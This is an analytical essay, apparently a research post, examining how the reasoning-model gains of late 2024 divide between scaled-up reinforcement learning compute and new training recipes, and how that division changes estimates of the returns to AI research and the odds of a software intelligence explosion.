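By mid-2024, a freely available base model was good enough for the recipe to work. This supports catch-up scaling for the months just before o1, when the missing pieces were the recipe and the willingness to run it at length. We can infer little from this about 2022 or 2023. If the base models of those years would have failed as DeepSeek's first two did, RL was not neglected then, and the small budgets were sensible.

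Even within R1-Zero's run, the effects of the recipe are hard to separate from those of compute. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. DeepSeek changed only one setting, and the change worked by letting the model use more compute on each attempt.

### Tasks and environments

RL also needs problems to train on, which are a separate input from compute and algorithms. For R1, DeepSeek assembled about 80,000 reasoning problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably. For more than 7,000 programming problems without public tests, it had an older model write programs that generate test cases. It then discarded tests that correct human solutions failed and, from the rest, kept those that caught incorrect solutions.

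Developers now buy much of this material. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies that sell RL environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. A copy of a shopping or delivery website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Doctors, lawyers and accountants work on contract to design tasks and write grading standards. Epoch AI estimates that data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, including RL environments, is in the billions of dollars.

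Other tasks come from automated methods that took research to develop. One public project, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept a change only if it made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing that had worked before. After this and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, less than 5% of the total. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub to train V3.2.

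Sometimes the improvement comes purely from a new idea. As a model gets better, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt, and those problems stop providing a training signal. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined existing problems into harder ones. Models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters improved more when trained on these than on the original problems, with the same RL algorithm and no new source of data.

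So some better data is bought, such as a copied website, and some comes from research, such as joining problems together. Measures of software progress compare capability with training compute, so if a model improves because its developer spent a billion dollars on tasks, the gain is counted as more efficient software. If that spending also started close to zero, environments are a second neglected input, and part of what looks like new ideas is developers catching up on that input.

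Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and GPT-5, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. Their claim comes from an industry newsletter, not from OpenAI, and it doesn't show how much of the gains came from more RL compute, which they emphasise, and how much from better tasks. They also estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of 2025, used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. This suggests that a developer could compete without using much RL compute if its other inputs were good enough.

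### Does RL add ability or draw it out?

When RL raises a model's first-try accuracy, it may have taught the model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it may have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries.

To see how the measure works, suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of tries and another on 2%. After RL, it solves the first on 90% of tries and never solves the second. Its average score on one try, or pass@1, has risen from 11% to 45%. With 128 tries, though, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The trained model reaches only 50%. RL has made the model much more useful but has also reduced the range of problems it can solve.

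Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions trained by RL, using tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better when given a few tries at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In another run, RL raised the success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one try, but lowered it with 256.

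Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was already fairly likely to write the trained models' solutions. Unlike RL, distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's worked solutions, raised scores at every k. They concluded that RL, as people then practised it, draws out reasoning that the base model already has.

One objection is that a model given many tries can guess the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a try only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024.

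But guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. They also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. These samples are small, but they show that the base models were often solving the problems rather than guessing.

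The scale of the training is a more serious limitation. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by The Decoder, pointed out that the models had trained only on two narrow sets of mathematics problems, which suit controlled comparisons but can't show the fundamental limits of RL. Yue agreed that OpenAI's models probably had fine-tuning and distillation that his lacked.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got the opposite result on a kind of puzzle no model could have seen before. They turned an old browser game about sorting robots into a new programming language and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 742 puzzles of one type. The original model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries, but after training it solved all of them.

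This result depended on the training recipe. When only complete solutions were rewarded, no attempt received a reward, so the model learned nothing. With partial credit for each test passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no complete solutions. Sun and colleagues therefore started with partial credit and then switched to the strict reward. The model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, or around 350,000 attempts at 768 per step, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. A developer would have wasted the compute by using the wrong reward, and even with the right one would have concluded that the method didn't work if they had stopped before the rise.

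Sun and colleagues also point to ProRL, an earlier study in which long RL runs extended what a model could solve on letter puzzles where the base model was weak. Their own trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025), which tested mathematics, found less transfer. RL greatly improved the skills it trained, but models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

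Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and within that range RL improved first-try accuracy but never pass@128. When they applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42% on problems beyond the pretraining range.

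By this account, Yue and colleagues found no new ability because they tested familiar kinds of mathematics and programming, while Sun and colleagues found some because their puzzle was new. RL still depended on what the model had already seen. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue put problems in an unfamiliar setting, RL failed if at most 0.1% of the pretraining data used that setting and worked well if 1% did. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar threshold. Models that had seen examples combining two problems learned through RL to solve chains of three to five, while models that knew only the separate skills did not improve.

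A little outside help can provide that starting point. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then ran three rounds of a different procedure, each time finding problems at the edge of what the model could solve, fine-tuning it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and applying RL. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. This is a large gain from about 60 worked solutions, though some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

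The difference between adding an ability and drawing out an existing one is also partly a matter of degree. Setlur and Kumar argue that RL goes beyond the base model when it teaches the model to chain skills it already has, such as attempting a step, checking it and revising it. Suppose a solution needs ten such steps and the base model performs each one correctly 30% of the time. It will complete the chain about once in 170,000 tries, so the problem would almost certainly appear unsolvable even in a test that allows 1,024 tries. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 60% of the time, which is in practice a new ability even though the base model could already perform each step.

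To the extent that RL draws out ability a model already has, earlier pretraining deserves part of the credit for the jump in late 2024. Developers had already built that ability through larger training runs and better data, but it did not show up on benchmarks that allow only one try. Part of the jump would then be several years of progress appearing in scores all at once. This would also explain why the first reasoning models needed so little RL compute, since getting a model to use an ability it already has should take much less training than teaching it from nothing.

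### Ideas that are worth more with more compute

Pretraining offers a precedent for an idea whose value depends on compute. Before the Transformer, most language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds and measured how much more compute the LSTM needed to reach the same performance. Epoch AI quotes their original figures. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. (The current version of the paper gives 7.9 and 29 times, at two levels of performance, and about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017.)

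On the original figures, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.6. Annual measurements of software efficiency against the LSTM would therefore have shown steady progress even if research had stopped in 2017, as long as developers kept building larger Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a modern Transformer design, whose measured efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

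Estimates of the Transformer's contribution depend just as heavily on the method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credits it with about 20% of the gains from better algorithms over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues, who let the Transformer's advantage grow with compute, credit the Transformer with 72% of the gains they could account for.

Another of their examples is closer to RL. Around 2020, developers had a formula for dividing compute between making a model larger and training it on more text, but it gave too little to text. In 2022, researchers published a better formula, known as Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following it made training 3.7 times as compute-efficient at 2023 compute levels, although they don't know how many developers had used the old one. Training text had been neglected, and correcting the balance required no extra compute. But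 it took research to discover this, and the gain counts as algorithmic progress.

These estimates involve a lot of extrapolation, because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, while the 72% and the factor of 3.7 apply to compute budgets many thousands of times larger. The estimates also leave out RL. But a reasoning recipe could easily behave like the Transformer, with a modest advantage in a small run and a large one in a big run. ScaleRL's advantage over the weaker recipe in the earlier worked example grew in this way. If reasoning recipes do behave like this, the gains from 2024 onwards needed an idea once and more compute every year, and a measure of software efficiency would credit all of them to ideas.

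### Why the credit has no unique division

The simplest case has two recipes and two amounts of RL compute. The scores here are invented.

| | Little RL compute | Much RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 30 | 35 |
| New recipe | 40 | 70 |

A developer that goes from the old recipe with little compute to the new recipe with a lot of compute gains 40 points. If it increases compute first, that adds 5 points and the new recipe then adds the other 35. If it adopts the new recipe first, that adds 10 points and the extra compute then adds 30. Averaging the two orders, as in the earlier split between training and thinking time, attributes 17.5 points to compute and 22.5 to the recipe.

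Compute alone adds 5 points, and the recipe alone adds 10. The other 25 points appear only when the developer has both, and averaging splits them equally between the two.

For many purposes, the individual entries are more useful than any division of the credit. The top row helps answer whether developers neglected RL before the new recipe existed, since more compute would have added only 5 points. The bottom row shows that scaling added 30 points after o1. It can therefore be true that RL compute was nearly useless under the old recipe and that it produced most of the gain under the new one.

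Few measurements exist for the top row, but DeepSeek ran a similar test with inference compute. It had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. R1 scored 79.8% with one answer per problem. Extra inference compute, at least when used this way, did little for the model without reasoning training. Nobody outside the main developers knows what a hundred times more RL compute would have done for GPT-4o under the old recipe, but DeepSeek's trouble with learned rewards suggests it would not have helped much.

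Adding the base model as a third factor also changes how the credit is divided. Suppose an older, weaker base model scores 20 with either recipe and either amount of compute, roughly as happened with DeepSeek's first two models, which RL failed to improve. The total gain from the older model to the final one is then 50 points. The base model, recipe and compute can be added in six different orders. Averaged over all six, the base model gets about 26 points of credit, the recipe 13 and compute 11. The recipe's credit falls from 22.5 points to 13, although its effect on the newer base model is unchanged.

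## How the attribution changes the estimated returns to research

The credit for the reasoning gain can be divided in more than one way, so anyone estimating the returns to research, r, has to choose a division. Using one set of published growth rates, r is just below 1 if research gets none of the credit and almost 2 if it gets all of it.

### The Jones model

Most estimates of r rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Epoch AI applies it to software:

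(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency, A. On the right, E is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ determines how much the pace rises with effort. Twice the effort gives twice the pace if λ is 1, but less if λ is lower, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth rate from the same effort.

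The returns to research are r = λ/β. To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = cA, where c is a constant. The equation then becomes

growth rate = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. That is the same condition as r > 1.

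The two exponents also determine how quickly progress speeds up, because each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half.

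A value of r below 1 means that progress is slowing, but it can still be fast. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next three take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first year.

The model has an odd feature for something that people use to forecast an intelligence explosion. Since A measures efficiency, its growth gives more AI researchers, not smarter ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. (His r is a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 under the same condition.)

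### An estimate from growth rates

Estimating λ and β separately takes more data than anyone has. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is easier to estimate if software efficiency has grown at a constant rate. That rate stays constant only if rising effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which means λ × g_E = β × g_A, where g_E and g_A are the growth rates of effort and efficiency. So r = g_A/g_E.

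Effort has two parts, the labour of researchers (L) and the compute they use for experiments (K). Suppose 1% more compute raises effort by ε_K percent and 1% more labour raises it by 1 − ε_K percent. Then

r = g_A / (ε_K × g_K + (1 − ε_K) × g_L)

where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of compute and labour. Ho and Whitfill estimate these quantities for leading AI companies after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 1.1 means multiplying by e^1.1, or about 3, each year.

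| Symbol | Value | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| g_A | 1.1 (3 times a year) | Estimates of training efficiency in language models |
| g_K | 1.3 (3.7 times a year) | OpenAI's annual spending on compute |
| g_L | 0.85 (2.3 times a year) | OpenAI's staff numbers |
| ε_K | 0.67 | Compute's share of research spending, which they guess is 59% to 75% |

Using a spending share for ε_K relies on the standard economic result that companies in a competitive market buy each input until its share of the budget matches its contribution to output.

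The denominator is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15, so r ≈ 1.1/1.15 ≈ 0.96. Software efficiency doubled slightly less than once for each doubling of research effort.

### Adding the reasoning gain

The threefold annual rate in this estimate comes mainly from work on pretraining, which is partly why Epoch AI calls it too conservative. We can therefore add the reasoning gain and see how r changes.

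Take the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training and spread it over two years. It adds ln(10)/2, or 1.15 a year, to the growth of software efficiency. Let φ be the fraction of the gain, on this logarithmic scale, that we credit to ideas and not to catch-up scaling. Then

r = (1.1 + 1.15φ)/1.15 ≈ 0.96 + φ

The result is simple because research effort, at Ho and Whitfill's rates, happens to grow about tenfold in two years, the same factor as the reasoning gain. If new ideas account for all of that gain, it alone adds one doubling of efficiency for each doubling of effort.

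| Credit to ideas (φ) | r | r with fixed compute for experiments | Change in the time for each successive doubling, with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0.96 | 0.32 | 64% longer |
| Half (0.5) | 1.46 | 0.49 | 28% longer |
| All (1) | 1.96 | 0.65 | 13% longer |

The last two columns apply a correction explained below, and the last also assumes that λ is 1. Before that correction, the attribution determines whether r is above or below 1. Any φ above about 0.04 pushes r over 1, but this reflects how close 0.96 is to the threshold more than anything about reasoning models.

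With full credit, software efficiency grows 9.5-fold a year, close to Ho's best guess of tenfold for all software progress. Epoch AI suggests that replacing the threefold rate with a tenfold rate should raise estimates of r several-fold. In this formula, that change only about doubles r, because r depends on the logarithm of the annual gain.

The first assumption behind these figures is that the reasoning gain doesn't overlap with the gains already in g_A. This is fairly safe if the threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023. It is less safe for newer estimates of a similar size, since some include post-training.

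Steady growth is a much worse assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, shows that r equals the ratio of growth rates only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. The ratio understates r when that growth is speeding up and overstates it when the growth is slowing down. A tenfold gain that arrives over two years and then stops would therefore make the ratio too low at first and too high later.

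The estimate of r also depends heavily on our choice to spread the gain over two years. Full credit adds 2 to r if we use one year instead, but only 0.5 if we use four. The size of the gain matters less. With two years and full credit, r is 1.43 for a threefold gain and 2.44 for a thirtyfold gain.

### When the chips are fixed

The formula for r describes a period in which the numbers of researchers and chips both grew. In the scenario that forecasters worry about, the number of AI researchers rises sharply while the number of chips for experiments stays the same, so each researcher has less and less compute to test ideas.

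Ho and Whitfill suggest a simple way to allow for this. If effort is K^ε_K × L^(1−ε_K) and K is fixed, doubling labour multiplies effort by only 2^(1−ε_K). The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ(1−ε_K)−β), and progress accelerates only if (1 − ε_K) × r is greater than 1. With ε_K at about two-thirds, the adjustment divides r by about three.

All three cases then fall below 1, as the table shows. Even crediting ideas with the whole tenfold gain gives only 0.65. The attribution still affects how quickly progress slows, since each doubling takes 13% longer than the last if ideas get full credit and 64% longer if they get none. But no way of dividing the gain would produce an acceleration. That would require r to exceed 3 before the correction and software efficiency to grow more than 30-fold a year. Ho's 80% range for software progress goes up to 50-fold a year, so an acceleration is possible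 within his uncertainty.

This conclusion depends on ε_K at least as much as on φ. Corrected r exceeds 1 when ε_K is below about 0.52 if ideas get full credit, but only below about 0.16 if they get none. If compute and labour matter equally, so that ε_K is 0.5, corrected r is 0.51 with no credit, 0.78 with half and 1.05 with full credit. The attribution can therefore determine whether corrected r exceeds 1, but only if experiments are less of a bottleneck than Ho and Whitfill assume.

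The division by three also assumes that labour can partly replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the same condition for this case and also analyse two others. If labour replaces compute more easily, no division is necessary. If it replaces compute less easily, research effort is limited however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case a constant human workforce would be enough to cause an explosion.

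We don't know which case is closest to the truth. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments must keep growing along with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they must, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that AI researchers might also waste less compute by catching bugs before a run and stopping runs once they have the answer.

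### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reaches a median r of 1.2 using a different method. It starts with an estimate for computer vision, where the data are better, and adjusts it step by step. Its r already allows for fixed chips, so it needs no further division. The last column of the table is a recalculation, which Forethought did not publish, that leaves out the adjustment for post-training and repeats the later steps.

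| Step | Forethought's r | Without the post-training factor |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2, because better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 for post-training | 4 | 2.8 |
| Reduce by about a quarter, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | 2.1 |
| Multiply by 9/16, because the scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 | 1.2 |
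| Reduce by three-tenths for easy gains used up by 2030 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The factor of 2 reflects the view that a more capable researcher is worth more than an extra copy of the old one. It is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5.

The factor of 1.45 includes reasoning training, since Forethought cites o1 as a product of post-training techniques. Forethought set the factor by judgement rather than measurement. Eth and Davidson had earlier allowed a factor of up to 2, because Anthropic informally estimated progress in post-training at threefold a year, about the same as its figure for training algorithms (2.8-fold). Forethought chose a smaller factor partly because returns might fall steeply when post-training has to keep improving the same base model.

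Dropping the post-training adjustment of 1.45 lowers r to about 0.8, which is below the threshold. But this treats everything in post-training as catch-up scaling, including better prompting and the software that lets models use tools. Those techniques need little training compute, so a rise in RL spending can't explain the gains from them. If half of the adjustment reflects genuine progress, r is about 1.0.

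Forethought assumes that software can improve tenfold about ten more times before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. It expects three of those improvements before AI can fully automate research, so r loses three-tenths of its value by then, or about 0.5 in Forethought's own calculation. Reducing the lower figure by three-tenths gives 0.8. Subtracting 0.5 would give 0.7, but the proportional reduction follows Forethought's reasoning more closely.

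Crossing the threshold of r = 1 makes only a small difference to the pace of early software progress. In Forethought's model, where λ is 0.6 and labour has half the weight in research effort, each early doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 5% more if r is 0.8. Forethought's range for r is also very wide, from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 58% chance that r is above 1. Dividing the whole range by 1.45 still leaves a chance of about 41%.

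Forethought also makes separate reductions for two effects of fixed hardware. It goes from 4 to 3 because researchers can run fewer experiments than they otherwise would have. It applies the factor of 9/16 because researchers have to keep searching for algorithms at the same scale. In the past, each new generation of hardware let them search at a scale that nobody had explored, where some discoveries were easy.

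To estimate this effect, Forethought compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed, which leaves out gains that appear only at larger scales, and found a doubling time of 16 months. The rate of progress OpenAI measured is therefore 9/16 of the rate Epoch AI measured. But Epoch AI's data run to 2022 and OpenAI's only to 2019, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with scale.

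The reduction matters here because RL went through something similar. Running RL at a new scale let developers discover for the first time which settings worked there. Forethought's 9/16 applies to the whole estimate, including post-training, so it may already remove some of the gain that depended on growing RL compute. Removing the 1.45 as well would count part of that correction twice, so the recalculated 0.8 is probably somewhat too low.

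A larger disagreement is over how much to reduce r to account for compute for experiments no longer growing. Forethought reduces it by a quarter, whereas Ho and Whitfill reduce it by two-thirds. If Forethought had also reduced r by two-thirds and left everything else unchanged, including the full post-training factor, its median would have been about 0.5, which is a bigger change than removing all the credit for post-training.

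### Whether catch-up gains should lower r

In the calculations so far, we have assumed that gains from catch-up scaling are not evidence about the productivity of research. The usual argument is that a developer that has neglected part of its budget can correct this only once.

Every discovery, including the Transformer, can happen only once, and the Jones model already allows for this through β. Tadepalli cites removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing model size against training text as easy gains that AI research has used up. Estimates of r count both as ordinary software progress, so it would be inconsistent to leave out RL merely because it can't happen again.

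It matters more whether further research would produce similar gains. In the calculation above, full credit adds 1 to r because efficiency rose tenfold while research effort also rose about tenfold. We should expect the same addition in future only if we expect another such gain, on top of ordinary progress, each time cumulative research grows tenfold. If the next gain takes a hundredfold increase, it adds only 0.5, and if there are no more gains, r gets no addition.

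Repeated discoveries have some precedent, since developers gave too little compute to training text until 2022 and too little to RL until 2024. Nobody knew beforehand that either correction would help so much. Researchers had to test them, and for RL they also had to find a recipe that worked. An automated workforce would presumably run many more such tests, and it might be better than people at noticing where the compute budget is badly divided.

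Two cases are a weak basis for a trend, though, and we have no count of the searches that found nothing. The supply of underused inputs may also be limited. Once a developer has divided its compute well among the inputs it knows about, further gains must come from new kinds of input or from new methods that make an old one more valuable. RL fits the second description. If better recipes keep changing which inputs deserve more compute, research will keep creating opportunities for gains from reallocating it.

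Better training tasks may be the next input of this sort. Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI researchers could sustain an explosion by building better RL environments, without much more training compute. Developers already spend billions of dollars on data, so this input is hardly neglected. But if AI systems can design and check useful tasks themselves, they could produce far more of them than companies can now buy.

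Labs could still shift compute to RL with a fixed number of chips. In the earlier allocation model, moving RL from 0.1% to 20% of a fixed budget made effective compute 2.4 times as large. If every tenfold increase in research led to one reallocation of this size, it would add about 0.4 to r, rather than the 1 that a tenfold gain in effective compute would add. The estimate from growth rates would then be about 1.3 before the correction for fixed experimental compute and about 0.4 after it.

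Epoch AI has a different reason for thinking that published estimates of r are too high. Existing models treat software progress as a result of research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. Ho knows of none that allow for innovations becoming more valuable just because developers train larger models. Some of the measured progress would have happened without further research, so the models overestimate research's contribution.

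The attribution could change r, the estimated returns to research, about ninefold. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. The corresponding annual growth rates are about 0.80 and 0.09. Dividing both by the growth in research staff that Tadepalli uses, 0.86 a year, gives an r of 0.93 with all of the gains and 0.10 with only the scale-independent ones. The lower figure understates research productivity, since researchers also had to invent the innovations whose value grew with scale. It is closer to the right estimate for a world in which training compute has stopped growing, provided that new innovations are no better than the old scale-independent ones.

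Epoch AI's argument applies only partly to reasoning training. While RL used a tiny share of training compute, a developer with a fixed stock of chips could have made most of the same gains. Those gains are hard to repeat now that RL compute has caught up with pretraining compute. Scaling RL further requires more chips or a large cut in pretraining, so later gains would be hard to achieve with a fixed stock.

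Chan and colleagues list errors in both directions. Estimates from a period of rapidly growing compute tend to be too high for a world with fixed compute. But most estimates leave out post-training, which makes them too low. The reasoning gain is relevant to both errors, so adding it to software progress to fix the second may make the first worse.

### Training efficiency and the size of the workforce

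The reasoning gain also fits awkwardly into the model because it is a gain in training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers in the feedback loop depends on how much compute each one needs to run. Chan and colleagues note that existing estimates of r for AI research still use training efficiency, and that nobody knows how similar the returns are for training and runtime efficiency.

If a reasoning model thinks 30 times as long about each question, the same chips can answer only a thirtieth as many. Ho and Berg estimate that about half of the tenfold gain came from longer thinking. If we leave out that half because it doesn't enlarge the workforce, attributing the gain entirely to ideas adds 0.5 to r instead of 1. Leaving it out may be too strict, since a model that can solve a problem by thinking longer is more useful than any number of copies that can't solve it.

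Tadepalli deals with this by separating efficiency from capability. His main measure of efficiency is the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, which fell about 3.2-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025 after allowing for better hardware. A model that reaches the same score by thinking longer does not count as more efficient. He combines this measure with three estimates of training efficiency to get a growth rate of 0.92 a year. Dividing that by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

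In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. He estimates it from METR's time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time) and attributes 46% of their growth to software. He estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, and both returns have to exceed 1 for an explosion.

The attribution of reasoning gains matters less for the estimated returns on capability, because they are far above the threshold of 1. Those returns are proportional to software's share of the growth in time horizons, so at his central values that share would have to be less than about 13% for them to fall below 1. More than two-thirds of what he attributes to software could be RL scaling and the returns would still be above 1. His interval for capability is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22, but efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of his simulations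 and accounts for most of the uncertainty. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. His model leaves out compute for experiments, so it avoids the division by three by assumption.

### How much research went in

An estimate of r can also be wrong because of its denominator, the growth rate of research effort. If a researcher counts only half of the relevant work but the missing half grows at the same rate, the estimate is unaffected. The estimate is too low if the missing work grows more slowly than the counted work, and too high if it grows faster.

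| Estimate | Measure of research effort | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, Epoch AI | Tests of proposed changes to a chess program | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | Published research | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Published research | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | Staff and compute at OpenAI | 0.96 | None given |
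| AI efficiency, Tadepalli | Staff at leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The same article gives two estimates of r for language models, which differ by a factor of two. One measures research effort by published research in the field, and the other by OpenAI's staff and compute. Changing this measure therefore changes the estimate of r about as much as attributing all of the reasoning gain to new ideas instead of none of it.

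Neither measure is obviously right. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas from others, such as the computer vision work that the residual connections in Transformers drew heavily on. Counting company staff leaves out academics, whose number and compute probably grew more slowly. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research would raise their estimate. If effort grew at 0.9 a year instead of 1.15, r would be 1.2 with no credit for the reasoning gain and 2.5 with full credit.

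Other omissions have the opposite effect. Developers' spending on RL environments and expert-written tasks grew quickly but is not counted in the staff numbers or the compute spending. AI systems also do a growing share of the research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied only a small part of research effort over the period he studied, which is reasonable for most of that period but would not be for 2026. If effort grew at 1.5 a year, r would be about 0.7 with no credit for the reasoning gain and 1.5 with full credit.

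The chess estimate has much better data than the others. Volunteers record how much each change to the Stockfish program improves its play and how many tests they run, so Epoch AI could track effort and progress closely over time. For the other fields it analysed, it had little more than an average growth rate. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess result the most weight, although chess programs of this kind have little in common with language-model training. No developer has published a comparable record for reasoning training, which would include the research effort, RL compute and improvement for each change.

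## Whether progress slowed once reinforcement learning stopped being cheap

If developers got most of their gains by raising RL from a tiny share of training compute, progress should have slowed as RL came close to using as much compute as the rest of training, unless something else sped up. The main public benchmark trends show no such slowdown through November 2026. This is only modest evidence against catch-up scaling, because the expected slowdown was small and several other inputs grew over the same period.

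### How large a slowdown to expect

The simple allocation model from earlier gives a rough size. In that model, effective compute grows at a weighted average of two rates:

growth = (1 − σ) × g_P + σ × g_R

Here g_P and g_R are the continuous growth rates of pretraining and RL compute. Suppose again that σ is 0.2. Pretraining compute grows fourfold a year (g_P = 1.39), and RL compute grows tenfold every four months, as it did from o1 to o3 (g_R = 6.91). Effective compute then grows at a rate of 2.49, or 12-fold a year. Once RL compute can grow no faster than pretraining compute, the rate drops to 1.39, or fourfold a year.

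Other software progress makes the drop smaller. If it adds a threefold gain each year (1.10 in natural log units), the total rate falls from 3.59 to 2.49, or 31%. If each tenfold increase in RL compute took eight months instead of four, the slowdown would be only 14%. Nobody outside the main developers knows which pace is closer for 2025 as a whole.

In the four-month case, the rate falls by 1.10, which happens to equal the rate of all other software progress. If a developer's other software progress doubled in speed just as RL reached parity, the developer would show no slowdown.

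### Two forecasts

Josh You of Epoch AI made the first detailed forecast in May 2025. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, he wrote, it would catch up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. It would then grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

If RL compute grows 1,000-fold a year while total compute grows fourfold, RL compute grows 250-fold a year relative to the total. At that rate, RL compute starting at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in about 10 months, and starting at 0.1% would take about 15.

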